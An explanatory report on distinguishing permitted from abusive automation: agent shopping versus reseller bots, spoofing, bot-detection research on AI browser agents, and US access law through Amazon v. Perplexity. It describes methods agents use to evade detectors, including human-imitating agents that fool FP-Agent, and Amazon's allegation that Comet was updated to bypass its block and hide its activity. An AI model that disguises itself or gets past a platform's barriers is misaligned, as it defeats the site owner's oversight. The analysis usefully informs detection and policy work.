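# Rules for telling permitted automation from abuse that looks the same

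## When permitted and forbidden automation look the same

Websites, exchanges and legislatures make rules about which programs may read a page, buy goods or place trades on their own, and on what terms. Many of these rules are easy to apply because the forbidden conduct looks nothing like the permitted kind. For example, a program that tries ten thousand stolen passwords on a login page does not resemble a customer. The rules are hard to apply when permitted and forbidden acts leave the same record and the observer cannot see the fact that distinguishes them. Online shopping and futures trading each provide an example.

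A shop puts a limited run of game consoles on sale. One customer has told an AI agent (software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, here by operating a web browser) to buy one. The agent logs in to the customer's account, searches for the console and pays. A reseller, who hopes to sell consoles on at twice the price, runs a bot that also logs in to an account, searches for the console and pays. In both cases, the shop's records show a correct password, a search and a purchase. *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), from HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, gives a similar example in which a rapid checkout may come from a shopping assistant or a fraud operation, and notes that the behavior is the same but the intent differs.

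Intent may not be the missing fact that decides whether the shop permits a purchase. The purpose of the purchase matters if the shop's terms forbid buying for resale, but if they forbid all automated access, the customer's agent breaks them just as the reseller's bot does. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times among the platforms (the websites and services that an agent visits) whose terms now restrict automation. Under such terms the deciding fact is permission, and people disagree about who can give it, since the customer plainly agreed to the agent's visit but the shop perhaps did not. If a shop admits only software whose operator it knows, the operator's identity decides. If it sells two consoles per household, it needs to know whether this is the buyer's only purchase or one of four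 hundred that morning through four hundred accounts.

On a futures exchange, traders post offers to buy or sell a number of contracts at a stated price, and everyone can see how much is on offer at each price. Many traders read a large bid as a sign of demand, and the price may rise in response. Suppose one trader bids for 500 contracts, sees a related price drop a moment later, and cancels. Another trader places a small order to sell, then bids for 500 contracts at a slightly lower price, intending from the start to cancel the bid. Other traders' programs react to the large bid by buying from the small order, and the trader cancels the bid. The exchange's log shows that each large bid was cancelled less than a second after it was entered. The small sell order doesn't prove that the second trader meant to mislead anyone, since many honest traders keep orders on both sides of the market at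 once.

Only purpose separates the two traders. Both are allowed to use the exchange, the exchange can find out who they are, and their bids are the same size. US law calls the bait order spoofing and forbids it because of what the trader intended when placing it. Exchanges have largely solved the identity problem that websites now struggle with, but they still have to determine a trader's purpose.

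### What a website receives from a visitor

The shop knows so little because of how the web works. When someone clicks a link, the browser sends a request to the server, the computer that hosts the site. The request names the page and includes a few lines about the sender. The server returns the page's text and layout, and the browser then requests images and scripts, which are small programs that run in the browser. If the visitor has logged in, the browser also attaches a cookie, a token that the site issued at login, so that the site can connect each request with an account. Any program that has the cookie can send requests in the account holder's name.

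The request includes a user-agent string, which identifies the software and its version, such as Chrome on Windows or GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data. A programmer can write anything there. HUMAN Security found that a significant portion of the requests labeled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots did not come from those companies' infrastructure.

The IP address is harder to fake. The network sends the reply to that address, so a visitor who made one up would get no page back. But the address identifies a connection rather than a person. A household or a whole office may share one address, and a reseller can rent out other people's home connections, so that a customer's requests seem to come from ordinary houses.

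Site owners have long had two simple ways of keeping software out. One is robots.txt, a text file in which the owner lists which automated visitors may fetch which pages. Two lines are enough to ask GPTBot to stay off the whole site, but the file doesn't block anything, so a program that never reads it can still fetch the pages. The other is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle the visitor has to solve before going further, such as picking out the photographs that contain traffic lights. Its designers meant it to be easy for people and hard for software.

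According to Pattison and colleagues, for years most scrapers (programs that copy data from web pages) respected robots.txt, and before 2024 site owners could usually recognise automated visitors. The signs were the user-agent string, an IP address with a bad reputation, traces of a browser running without a screen, or a request rate no human could reach.

### How an AI agent differs from an older scraper

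A simple scraper is a short script that requests a page, pulls the price from a known position in the page's code and moves on to the next page. It doesn't display anything or run the page's scripts. It is fast but tends to break when the shop rearranges its pages.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes the loop in which an AI agent works. At each step, the model receives the current state of the page as an annotated screenshot, the page's underlying structure, or both. The model outputs a command, such as a click or text to type. Automation software carries out the command in a real browser, and the new state of the page goes back to the model. The agent can find a price on the page without being told where it is, and it can use the model's reasoning to solve a CAPTCHA.

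Using a real browser affects every signal in an agent's request. Many agents use a browser based on Chromium, the open-source code underneath Google Chrome, so they send the same generic user-agent string as ordinary visitors. Some run on the user's own computer, so their requests come from the user's home IP address. Pattison and colleagues describe agents that take over a browser where the user is already logged in, which also gives the agents the right cookie.

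Operators of abusive bots deliberately make them look like human visitors. Wang and colleagues list the methods that defeat basic detectors: changing IP addresses, altering the browser's visible traits, keeping the request rate low and imitating human movements. A shop that caught a program posing as a person used to have some reason to suspect the operator of bad intent. That inference is now a good deal weaker, because an honest customer's agent looks much the same without anyone having tried to hide anything.

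One answer is for agents to identify themselves. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, South (2025) says that agents "often act indistinguishably from users" and that this leaves gaps in accountability. South wants an agent to prove what its user has authorised it to do, while remaining recognisable as separate from the user. Few agents seem to do anything like this yet. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, reports that 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions that the security firm Arkose Labs observed between July and September 2026 disclosed no verified identity. Arkose has an interest in the matter, and the percentage depends on the firm's own judgement of which sessions were legitimate, which is hard to establish.

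### How much of this traffic there is

Reports that bots have overtaken people online often conflate all automated traffic with AI agents, which make up a small part of it. Even Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, does this. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a post on the company's blog, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write that "agent traffic" has crossed a threshold, and cite as evidence that more than half of traffic is now non-human. That half includes search-engine indexers, training crawlers and every other kind of bot.

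Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), published on 30 September, likewise puts automated traffic at more than half of what reaches the sites on its network. Cloudflare's public statistics rely on a classifier that scores each request from 1 to 99. Cloudflare's *Glossary* treats scores of 1 to 29 as likely automated and the rest as likely human, so the statistics count software as human if its requests look human enough to score 30 or above.

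The best recent figure for AI agents alone is far smaller. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted 9.8 million visitors over 30 days ending in late November and found that 44% were bots and 0.2% were agents browsing on someone's behalf. Packer counted visitors, whereas Cloudflare counts requests, and included only visitors whose software runs a page's scripts. The count therefore leaves out simple scrapers and AI assistants that only fetch a page's text to answer a question. The sample is a few dozen customers of Packer's own detection service, and the 0.2% excludes any agents the service failed to recognise. Still, the low figure is somewhat more credible because a seller of agent detection would benefit from reporting a higher one.

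The share may not stay low. Naghdy (2026), in *Agents act, LLMs recommend, People browse*, reports that weekly agent sessions in a study by Microsoft Clarity, a web-analytics service, nearly doubled in three weeks to almost 2 million. Packer calculates that the study's sessions still averaged less than one a day per website project. But a quarter of them reached a checkout, where a shop most needs to know whom it is dealing with.

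### Three kinds of rule

A rule-maker who cannot see the fact that decides whether automation is permitted can try to prove it from other evidence, require the visitor to supply it, or write a rule that does not depend on it. Most rules for automated conduct now in use or under discussion use one or more of these approaches.

Under an intent-based rule, the same act is lawful or unlawful depending on what the actor meant to do. The ban on spoofing, for example, prohibits placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they are filled. Such a rule closely fits the wrong it targets, since in theory a trader who cancels because the market moved does not break it. The drawback is that someone has to prove the trader's intent, usually long after the event.

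A registration-based rule permits automation only if its operator is known, listed or able to prove its identity. A website that admits only the crawlers on an approved list has such a rule. The visitor must then supply the missing information, but its identity doesn't show whether its use is permitted, since a reseller can identify itself too. Registration helps indirectly, by letting the platform know whom to expel or sue if something goes wrong.

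A capability-based rule bans certain tools or caps what any user can do, regardless of who they are or what their purpose is. A limit of two consoles per household is one example. The shop doesn't have to guess what the buyer wants, and it applies the limit to people and software alike. If the shop is trying to stop resale, the limit produces a false positive (a permitted act that the rule treats as forbidden) when it turns away a parent who wants three consoles for three children. It also produces a false negative when a reseller buys exactly two.

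The boundaries are less clear in practice. A limit per household works only if the shop can tell households apart, so the reseller with four hundred accounts can get around it unless the shop also checks identity. A ban on "bots that harm the service" is worded as a limit on tools, but whether it applies may depend on the bot's purpose, because someone has to decide what counts as harm.

### Two meanings of "identical"

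Better technology could help enforce a rule if permitted and forbidden acts differ in ways that reach the observer but that current tools miss. In other cases, the two may be impossible to tell apart from the act alone, however good the tools become.

The two cancelled bids are identical in the strong sense. The messages to the exchange can match in every respect except the sender's name and the time, and a more precise clock would not show why either trader sent them. Investigators can still prove spoofing with evidence from outside the act, such as hundreds of earlier orders, messages between colleagues or the code of a trading program.

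The consoles involve both kinds of sameness. It is hard but possible to tell whether a person or a program is at the keyboard. Wang and colleagues found that seven AI agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse in ways that distinguished them from people and from one another. But their classifier identifies products, and they say they designed it to work regardless of intent. A customer and a reseller can use the same product. When HUMAN Security examined traffic from publicly exposed installations of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program, it found everything from routine automation to fabricated referral traffic and rapid guessing of directory names on web servers, so a site owner who knew that a visitor was OpenClaw still would not have known which of these to expect.

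(The same HUMAN Security report contains the striking claim that only half of one percent separates benign from malicious automation. That number compares how much there is of each. It is not a measure of how alike they look.)

Looking at many purchases together may also reveal things that a single purchase doesn't, most obviously scale. A shop can't tell from one purchase that a reseller made four hundred. If it links accounts by delivery address, payment card or the timing of orders, it may find the reseller without learning anything about motive, though it has to keep and compare records on all its honest customers to do so. Linking accounts doesn't help the shop find a reseller who buys one console a month through a single account, because there are no other accounts to link.

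## What a website can tell about an automated visitor

Companies sell bot detection as a single service, but a shop that buys it usually wants to know three things: whether a program or a person is operating the browser, whose program it is, and whether the shop's rules permit the visit. Detecting automation doesn't establish whether a visit is permitted, since a reseller who buys forty consoles by hand breaks a rule against buying for resale, while a customer whose agent buys one console may break no rule. Identifying the software isn't enough either, as the mixed traffic from OpenClaw showed.

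Honest people can look automated too. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives the examples of a fan who automates a ticket purchase for the hour when sales open and a visually impaired visitor who uses a screen reader (software that reads pages aloud).

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) argues that the web has no way to tell apart personal agents (software that browses at a person's request), search crawlers, training crawlers and malicious bots, and that sites respond by blocking everything that isn't human. That is a little too strong, since Cloudflare now offers site owners separate controls for the best-known personal agents. But those controls sort visitors by product, which leaves the third question open.

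### How websites recognise agents

A website can try to recognise a kind of visitor by its fingerprint, a set of traits that tend to occur together. Some traits describe the browser, and scripts on the page can read them, such as the screen size, installed fonts, time zone or number of processor cores. Others describe behaviour, such as the gaps between keystrokes or the path of the mouse pointer. Wang and colleagues built their classifier, FP-Agent, to find out how much each type of trait reveals.

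They set up a website whose scripts recorded both, and gave each visitor a separate address on it so they knew who had produced each record. Seven agents visited: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and two open-source programs, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits, split between booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Fifty-six student volunteers did the same tasks on their own computers, which added 546 records. The researchers trained the classifier on 80% of the records and tested it on the rest. It had to label each test record as "human" or as one of the seven agents.

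The results are F1 scores, which combine two measures. Take the label "Comet". Precision is the share of records with that label that really came from Comet. Recall is the share of Comet's records that received the label. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score reaches 1 only if precision and recall are both perfect, and it falls towards 0 if either one does. With several labels, researchers usually compute an F1 score for each and average them.

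Recall alone can be badly misleading. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on a single trait, the straightness of the cursor's path. It caught every agent because it labelled every visitor an agent. Recall was 100%, but precision was only about 33%, since a third of the visitors were agents. The F1 score was 0.5 for the "agent" label and 0 for "human" and "bot", an average of 0.17.

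In Wang and colleagues' test, a classifier scored an F1 of about 0.82 using only browser traits and about 0.999 using only behavioural traits. Browser traits did worse mainly because they describe the machine more than the agent. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome all produced the same browser fingerprint on the same Mac, so the classifier labelled all three as Atlas. A few agents did have unusual traits. ChatGPT Agent, for example, which runs on OpenAI's computers, always reported 13 processor cores and a single installed font, Calibri.

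The behavioural differences were much larger. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted whole passages into text fields, and Claude for Chrome normally filled a field in one step without pressing any keys. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys, with average gaps of 1.4 to 9.5 milliseconds. The students typed far more slowly and less regularly, and they often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

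People scrolled smoothly, while agents moved the page in jumps. Skyvern and Manus tended to jump straight to the item they needed, probably because they could locate it from the page's code. Other agents scrolled down in short bursts, perhaps because they looked at a new screenshot after each one. The clearest difference was that an agent's pointer appeared on the button it clicked, without travelling across the screen as a person's did.

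### How far the FP-Agent result reaches

These scores depend on the classifier having seen the same tasks before. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the behavioural F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the browser traits brought it back to between 0.93 and 0.97.

A re-analysis in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) makes FP-Agent's results less reassuring. FP-Agent's seven agents ran on only seven devices. The re-analysis used the browser's environment to separate agents from people, and measured success on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The model scored 0.980 when the test could include devices it had been trained on, and 0.618 when the test excluded them. It had apparently learned, in large part, to recognise the laboratory's machines.

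Wang and colleagues also compared FP-Agent with Cloudflare's free tools. They turned on two controls, one that blocks AI crawlers and assistants by name and one that blocks AI bots in general, and sent all seven agents to the site again. Cloudflare stopped only Manus. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it had identified itself.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent six agents to sites with various common defences (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). With default settings, five of the six got past Cloudflare's free bot-blocking.

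The comparison is still somewhat unfair to Cloudflare, because FP-Agent was trained on the same agents it then had to find, and Cloudflare has since launched a product that works on similar principles. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Precursor to catch bots by watching entire sessions* (2026), the company released Precursor in July to follow a visitor's behaviour throughout a visit instead of testing it once on arrival. Verdict reports that Precursor is an optional part of Cloudflare's package for large customers. The one-in-seven result therefore applies to the free protection a small site gets, and is weak evidence of how well a large shop's paid protection would work.

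### Identifying the software

FP-Agent's labels already name products, and *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) goes further by adding evidence from the network. Before a browser sends a request over an encrypted connection, it lists the encryption methods it can use, in order of preference. Each request then includes headers, which are lines about the sender. Different software produces different lists and headers, and a server can record both even if the visitor never runs a script.

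Kang and colleagues tested six agent systems: AutoGen, Browser Use, Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern. Each made 30 runs through seven pages containing small puzzles. Thirty people went through the same pages, and three conventional crawlers made 30 visits each. On one page, a button appeared only when the pointer passed over a panel. Of the agents, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it.

Network traits identified some agents easily. In 89% of Browser Use's requests, the headers contained combinations that no ordinary browser would send. But Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked almost the same at this level. A classifier that relied on encryption traits alone, or on headers alone, never once identified Gemini correctly. Behavioural traits separated all six agents from one another and from people, with 100% accuracy. (The crawlers don't run scripts and so left no behaviour to record, but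 their network traits gave them away almost every time.)

A shop would like to identify a visitor before the visitor pays. After three requests, Kang and colleagues' classifier had an F1 score above 60%, relying mostly on network traits because the visitor had hardly done anything yet. The score rose as the visitor did more. Kang and colleagues suggest that a site show an unimportant page first and decide what to serve next once it has identified the visitor. FP-Agent's combined score levelled off after about a minute, which may be too late if the agent only has to log in and press "buy".

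The 100% accuracy comes from a small experiment of 210 visits. To protect participants' privacy, all 30 people used the researchers' own laptop, so the participants' network traits describe only one computer. The researchers partly addressed this by removing the traits most likely to reveal a particular machine. Accuracy stayed at 100% because the behavioural traits were enough.

FP-Agent and the system built by Kang and colleagues both choose from a fixed list of labels, so they can only label a new agent as one already on the list or as human. Both studies also used agents that weren't trying to hide. Kang and colleagues discuss how hard it would be for an opponent to imitate a person, but leave testing this to future work.

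The most serious gap for a rule-maker is that neither study included any abuse. Every agent carried out harmless instructions on a site that belonged to the researchers. If Comet had been told to buy one console in half of its trials and to buy for a reseller in the other half, the right label would have been "Comet" every time, because the labels identified the agent and not its purpose.

### Agents that imitate people

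Later work has tested agents that do try to pass as human. Choudhary and colleagues first examined detectors that label each session either "human" or "bot", using 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude operated a browser. Three of the four detectors classified 30% to 39% of the sessions as human. The detectors had been trained on people and simple scripts, and an agent doesn't closely resemble either.

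When the researchers added "agent" as a third label, their classifiers identified every agent session, including those that imitated human mouse movement. The classifiers detected a side effect of the software that operated the browser, not anything about how the model reasoned. All the agent sessions used the same automation software, so the result may not apply to agents that work differently.

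Fayolle and colleagues found that an agent can get past a website's defences and still be recognised. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, with one of the models tested, passed every defence on the test sites. But the researchers could tell all six agents from people and from one another by their network and browser traits. Settings advertised as "stealth" often made an agent easier to recognise.

The most recent result is worse for defenders. Nilforushan and colleagues tested the published FP-Agent model on an agent they had built to imitate people. The model classified all of the agent's 30 sessions as human, although it still caught ordinary agents. The timing between the agent's actions still differed from a person's, and a better detector might use that. But the F1 of 0.999 evidently came from tests on agents whose developers had made little effort to disguise them.

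A shop that detects an agent disguised as a human has some reason to be suspicious, but the disguise isn't proof of abuse, because honest developers may disguise their agents too. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026) treats human-like behaviour as a design goal for ordinary phone agents, on the grounds that users want these agents and platforms have reasons to shut them out. Safety is another motive. Zychlinski (2025) points out in *A Whole New World* that a hostile site that can recognise agents can single them out for attack, which gives honest developers a reason to make theirs blend in.

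### Why a good agent detector finds little abuse

Suppose, however, that a shop has an excellent detector and nobody evades it. In this invented example, the shop receives 100,000 visits, 90,000 from people and 10,000 from agents. Of the agents' visits, 500 are abusive, meaning here that the agent buys for resale against the shop's rules. The detector catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people.

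| Visitor | Visits | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90,000 | 900 |
| Agents, harmless | 9,500 | 9,405 |
| Agents, abusive | 500 | 495 |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,800 |

The detector flags 10,800 visits, of which 495 (4.6%) are abusive. If the shop blocks every flagged visit, it turns away more than twenty harmless visitors for each reseller it stops.

A better detector would barely change this, because it detects agents and most agents in the example are harmless. Even a perfect detector would flag exactly the 10,000 agent visits, and 5% of those would be abusive.

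The share of flags that are correct also depends on the shop's rule. If the terms ban every agent, then 9,900 of the 10,800 flags are correct, or about 92%. The same detector looks much better under this rule, although it provides no new information about the visitors. The rule makes being automated the offence, so the shop loses the 9,405 harmless visits.

Even when the system is used to detect agents, its precision depends on how common they are. On a test set with equal numbers of agents and people, it would have an F1 of 0.99. But Packer found that agents made up only 0.2% of visitors. At that rate, 100,000 visits include 200 by agents. If the rest are by people, the detector flags 198 agents and 998 people, so about five out of six flagged visits would be by people. Published F1 scores come from test sets in which agents are plentiful, so a shop can't assume that it will get the same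 precision.

To find resellers, the shop needs evidence that is more common among resellers than among honest customers, including those who use agents. Suppose the buyer pays with a card already used on several other accounts in 80% of abusive visits and in 0.5% of all other visits, perhaps because a family shares a card. Of the 10,800 flagged visits, 396 abusive ones and about 52 harmless ones would involve such a card, so resellers would account for 88% of the flagged visits with a shared card.

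The agent detector contributes something to that result. Without it, the shop would have to look for shared cards among all 100,000 visits. It would find 400 abusive visits and about 498 harmless ones, so fewer than half of its suspects would be resellers. But checking for shared cards raises the proportion of abuse among flagged visits from 4.6% to 88%, and it would also help catch a reseller who did all the buying by hand.

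### Evidence about permission comes late

The reseller's first order looks like anyone else's. The shop can link accounts by a shared card, or notice how much the reseller is buying, only as more orders come in. The best evidence of resale is an advertisement for the consoles on another site, but the reseller probably won't post one until they have the consoles or are sure of getting them.

The volume of a visitor's activity is informative only when compared with normal activity. Cloudflare notes that a bot's request may not look unusual among the trillions that cross its network, yet may stand out from the habits of one site's legitimate users. Forty orders in an hour would be strange for a household but normal for a school supplier. A new shop, or an established one on the day of a popular release, has little basis for judging what is normal.

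Some security products now start from the account rather than the browser. In March, Cloudflare (2026) announced Account Abuse Protection, a service to prevent fraud by "bots and humans" alike. This is closer to what the shop wants to know, because a rule against resale applies to both, but it requires the shop to link each customer's visits. According to Verdict, Precursor avoids this by processing behavioural signals without attaching them to identities, lasting profiles or login data. That protects customers' privacy, but Precursor's signals therefore can't show that forty accounts belong to one reseller.

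Past conduct can help a website judge a returning visitor. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes BotBase, a directory of known bots and agents in which an operator that abuses the network's trust loses its verified status. The penalty applies only after at least one abuse, and it applies to the software's operator, so if one customer of a popular agent misbehaves, removing the agent's status also punishes its other customers.

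The delay matters less when the platform can still undo the act. A shop that ships consoles the next day can compare orders overnight and cancel the suspicious ones. A seller of electronic tickets may have only a few seconds to do so, unless it delays delivery for everyone.

A publisher can't take an article back once an agent has fetched it, and the request can look the same whether the text will be used to answer one reader's question or added to a company's training data. Any evidence of how the text was used will probably come from the company's records or from what its model later produces.

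## Whose permission counts under computer-access law

A site owner who cannot tell what a visitor wants can still try to keep the visitor out. In the United States, the main law for doing so is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986 to target hackers. The Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet. A company can also sue under the Act, usually by showing that the intrusion cost at least $5,000 within a year.

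Congress did not define "access" or "without authorization". Courts take "access" to mean roughly entering a computer system or part of one, and requesting a page from a server is normally enough. They give "without authorization" its ordinary meaning, without permission. Congress did define "exceeds authorized access", which means having permission to enter a computer but using that entry to obtain or alter information one has no right to obtain or alter.

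These words leave open who must give permission. When a customer logs in to her account with an online shop, both she and the shop agree to it. When her brother logs in at her request, she agrees, but the shop may never have considered the matter. If the shop then writes to tell him to stay away, only she agrees. If a thief logs in, neither agrees. The shop's server receives the same password in all four cases. The customer's login is clearly lawful and the thief's clearly a crime, but whether the brother's is lawful depends on whether an account holder's permission is enough.

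California's version, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), is broader in one respect that matters for AI agents. It also covers a person who knowingly and without permission *causes* someone else's computer to be accessed.

### Permission from the user and from the platform

In 2008, Power Ventures ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks in one place. Users supplied their Facebook passwords, and Power's software logged in for them. That December, Power offered $100 to users who recruited a hundred friends, and with the users' consent its software sent invitations through their Facebook accounts. Facebook wrote to Power demanding that it stop, and blocked its IP address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued.

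The case reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. In 2016 the judges ruled that Power's access to Facebook's computers was unauthorized after Facebook's letter arrived. Until then, Power could reasonably have thought that the users' consent was enough. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the holding as allowing a platform to revoke a third party's access even if users shared their passwords voluntarily. The judges gave the example of a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and walks into the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw him out and forbid him to come back, even though his friend gave him permission to use the box. The judges also found Power liable under the California law.

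In the judges' view, breaking Facebook's terms of use would not by itself have violated the computer-access law. The rule is fairly easy to apply because a court needs Facebook's cease-and-desist letter and its date, and doesn't have to determine what Power wanted. It also gives the platform a veto it can use for any reason, including to keep its customers away from a competitor.

### Bad purposes and public pages

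Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a valid login for a licence-plate database. He took money to look up a plate for an acquaintance, who turned out to be helping the FBI. His department allowed searches only for police work, and prosecutors argued that he had exceeded his authorized access.

The Supreme Court disagreed in 2021, by six votes to three. It held that a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are closed to them, such as particular files or databases, but not by entering an open part for a bad reason. The majority described this as asking whether the gates are up or down. They warned that if breaking a usage policy were a crime, the Act would attach "criminal penalties to a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", a passage quoted in IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. Justice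 Thomas argued in dissent that permission usually comes with a purpose. For example, a valet may drive a customer's car to park it, but not for a joyride.

The CFAA is a poor tool against resale. A reseller who buys consoles through his own valid account opens the same pages as any other customer, and after Van Buren his plan to resell them probably doesn't matter. In a footnote, the majority left open whether only a technical barrier can restrict access or whether a contract or policy can too.

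Some web pages are open to anyone. hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles and used them to predict, for employers, which workers were likely to leave. In 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter like Facebook's and began to block its software. hiQ sued and won a preliminary injunction (a court order that applies until trial) that stopped LinkedIn from blocking it. The Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the case in light of Van Buren, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit reached the same result. It reasoned, in a passage the IAPP article quotes, that the public parts of websites "lack limitations on access". If anyone may look at a page, there is no permission to revoke, so a letter probably changes nothing under the CFAA. Power's case was different because the Facebook data it took was behind a login.

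hiQ still lost in the end. Later in 2022 a district judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site.

Meta sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data. It relied on its contract with Bright Data, which had Facebook and Instagram accounts, and didn't bring a CFAA claim. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled against Meta. He read Meta's terms as covering only people's use of the two services as account holders, so they didn't bind someone who collected public pages while logged off. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped anything while logged in.

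These cases allow a lot of scraping of public pages, but they help a shopping agent much less because it has to log in before it can buy anything.

### Harm in place of permission

Trespass to chattels, an older claim, depends less on whose permission counts. It protects movable property, including servers. The owner has to show that someone interfered with the property and either harmed it or deprived the owner of its use.

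eBay used this claim in 2000 against Bidder's Edge, which copied listings from many auction sites so that people could search them together. Its software visited eBay about 100,000 times a day and at times made up as much as 1.5% of the requests eBay received. eBay had refused permission and tried to block the software. There was little sign that the visits slowed the site down. The judge granted a preliminary injunction anyway, on the ground that Bidder's Edge was using part of eBay's capacity, and that if he allowed it, others would do the same until customers couldn't get through.

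The California Supreme Court set a stricter test for trespass in Intel v. Hamidi (2003). Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six emails critical of the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff over almost two years. Intel told him to stop and tried to filter out the messages, but he got around the filters. By four votes to three, the court found no trespass, because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor threatened to stop them working properly. The time employees lost reading the emails didn't count. The majority accepted the Bidder's Edge ruling only as a case about threatened overload.

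A harm test is attractive when permitted and forbidden automation look alike, because the owner can measure the load on a server without knowing who the visitors are or why they came. But it permits nearly everything a shop is likely to worry about. One agent buying one console uses about as much server capacity as a person does, and so does one reseller. Amazon's complaints about agents concern security, customers' data and the way people shop, which are hard to treat as damage to a machine under Hamidi. In 2024, a federal judge likewise dismissed X's trespass claim against Bright Data because X hadn't plausibly alleged that scraping impaired its servers.

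### How Comet shops on Amazon

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the courts dealt for the first time with software that works out its own route through a website. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser with a built-in AI agent called the Assistant. Comet became generally available in October 2025.

PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* describes how the Assistant works, based on Perplexity's appeal brief. The user clicks a tab in the corner of the browser and asks for something, such as a coffee grinder. The Assistant then runs the usual loop of an AI agent across two computers. The user's browser sends each screenshot or copy of the page's code, encrypted, to Perplexity's servers and carries out the instruction they return. Perplexity's servers never connect directly to Amazon's, according to the brief, and an expert witness for Amazon conceded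 that there were "no direct requests from Perplexity".

The Ninth Circuit later described the same loop, in a passage that Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* reproduces, and added that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". It needs direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity. One side based its case on the user's direction, and the other on Perplexity's instructions.

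### From the first warning to the appeal

Amazon had objected to Perplexity's shopping tools before. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* recounts the history given in Amazon's complaint. An earlier feature, Buy with Pro, placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. When Comet appeared, Amazon told Perplexity that agents had to act openly in its store and that Comet could not operate there. A Perplexity executive replied that Comet wasn't "agentic", although the company's marketing called it that. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet. Amazon alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got past it.

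Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September and sent a formal demand on 31 October. On 4 November it sued under the CFAA and the CDAFA.

On 9 March 2026 the district judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She followed Power Ventures and found that Perplexity probably lacked authorization because Amazon had not given it, whether or not the users had, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit suspended it on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal in June.

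The judges evidently found the case hard. According to a Reuters report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key that Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Tung said. Judge John Hinderaker remarked that lawmakers had not written the 1986 law for AI, and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

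On 4 August the three judges unanimously lifted the injunction. They held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, because the users had. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the panel that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon asked the court to reconsider. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

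### What the two sides wanted from the law

Amazon could point to facts very similar to those in Power Ventures. Users had consented, but the platform had refused permission in writing and put up a barrier, which the company bypassed. Amazon's complaint compared the conduct to burglary, arguing that Perplexity's trespass was no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

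Amazon thought concealment made this worse. In its complaint, it accuses Perplexity of deliberately configuring Comet not to identify the agent's activity. In its October letter, Amazon (2025) linked openness to the security of customers' private data, and said that without openness a store and an agent's developer couldn't discuss how to improve shopping. These are serious points, because if an agent makes a mistake in a customer's account, Amazon may have to deal with the refund and the angry customer. It also can't easily investigate an agent it mistook for a person. According to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026), Amazon argued in its petition for reconsideration that website owners are best placed to guard against agents that go wrong.

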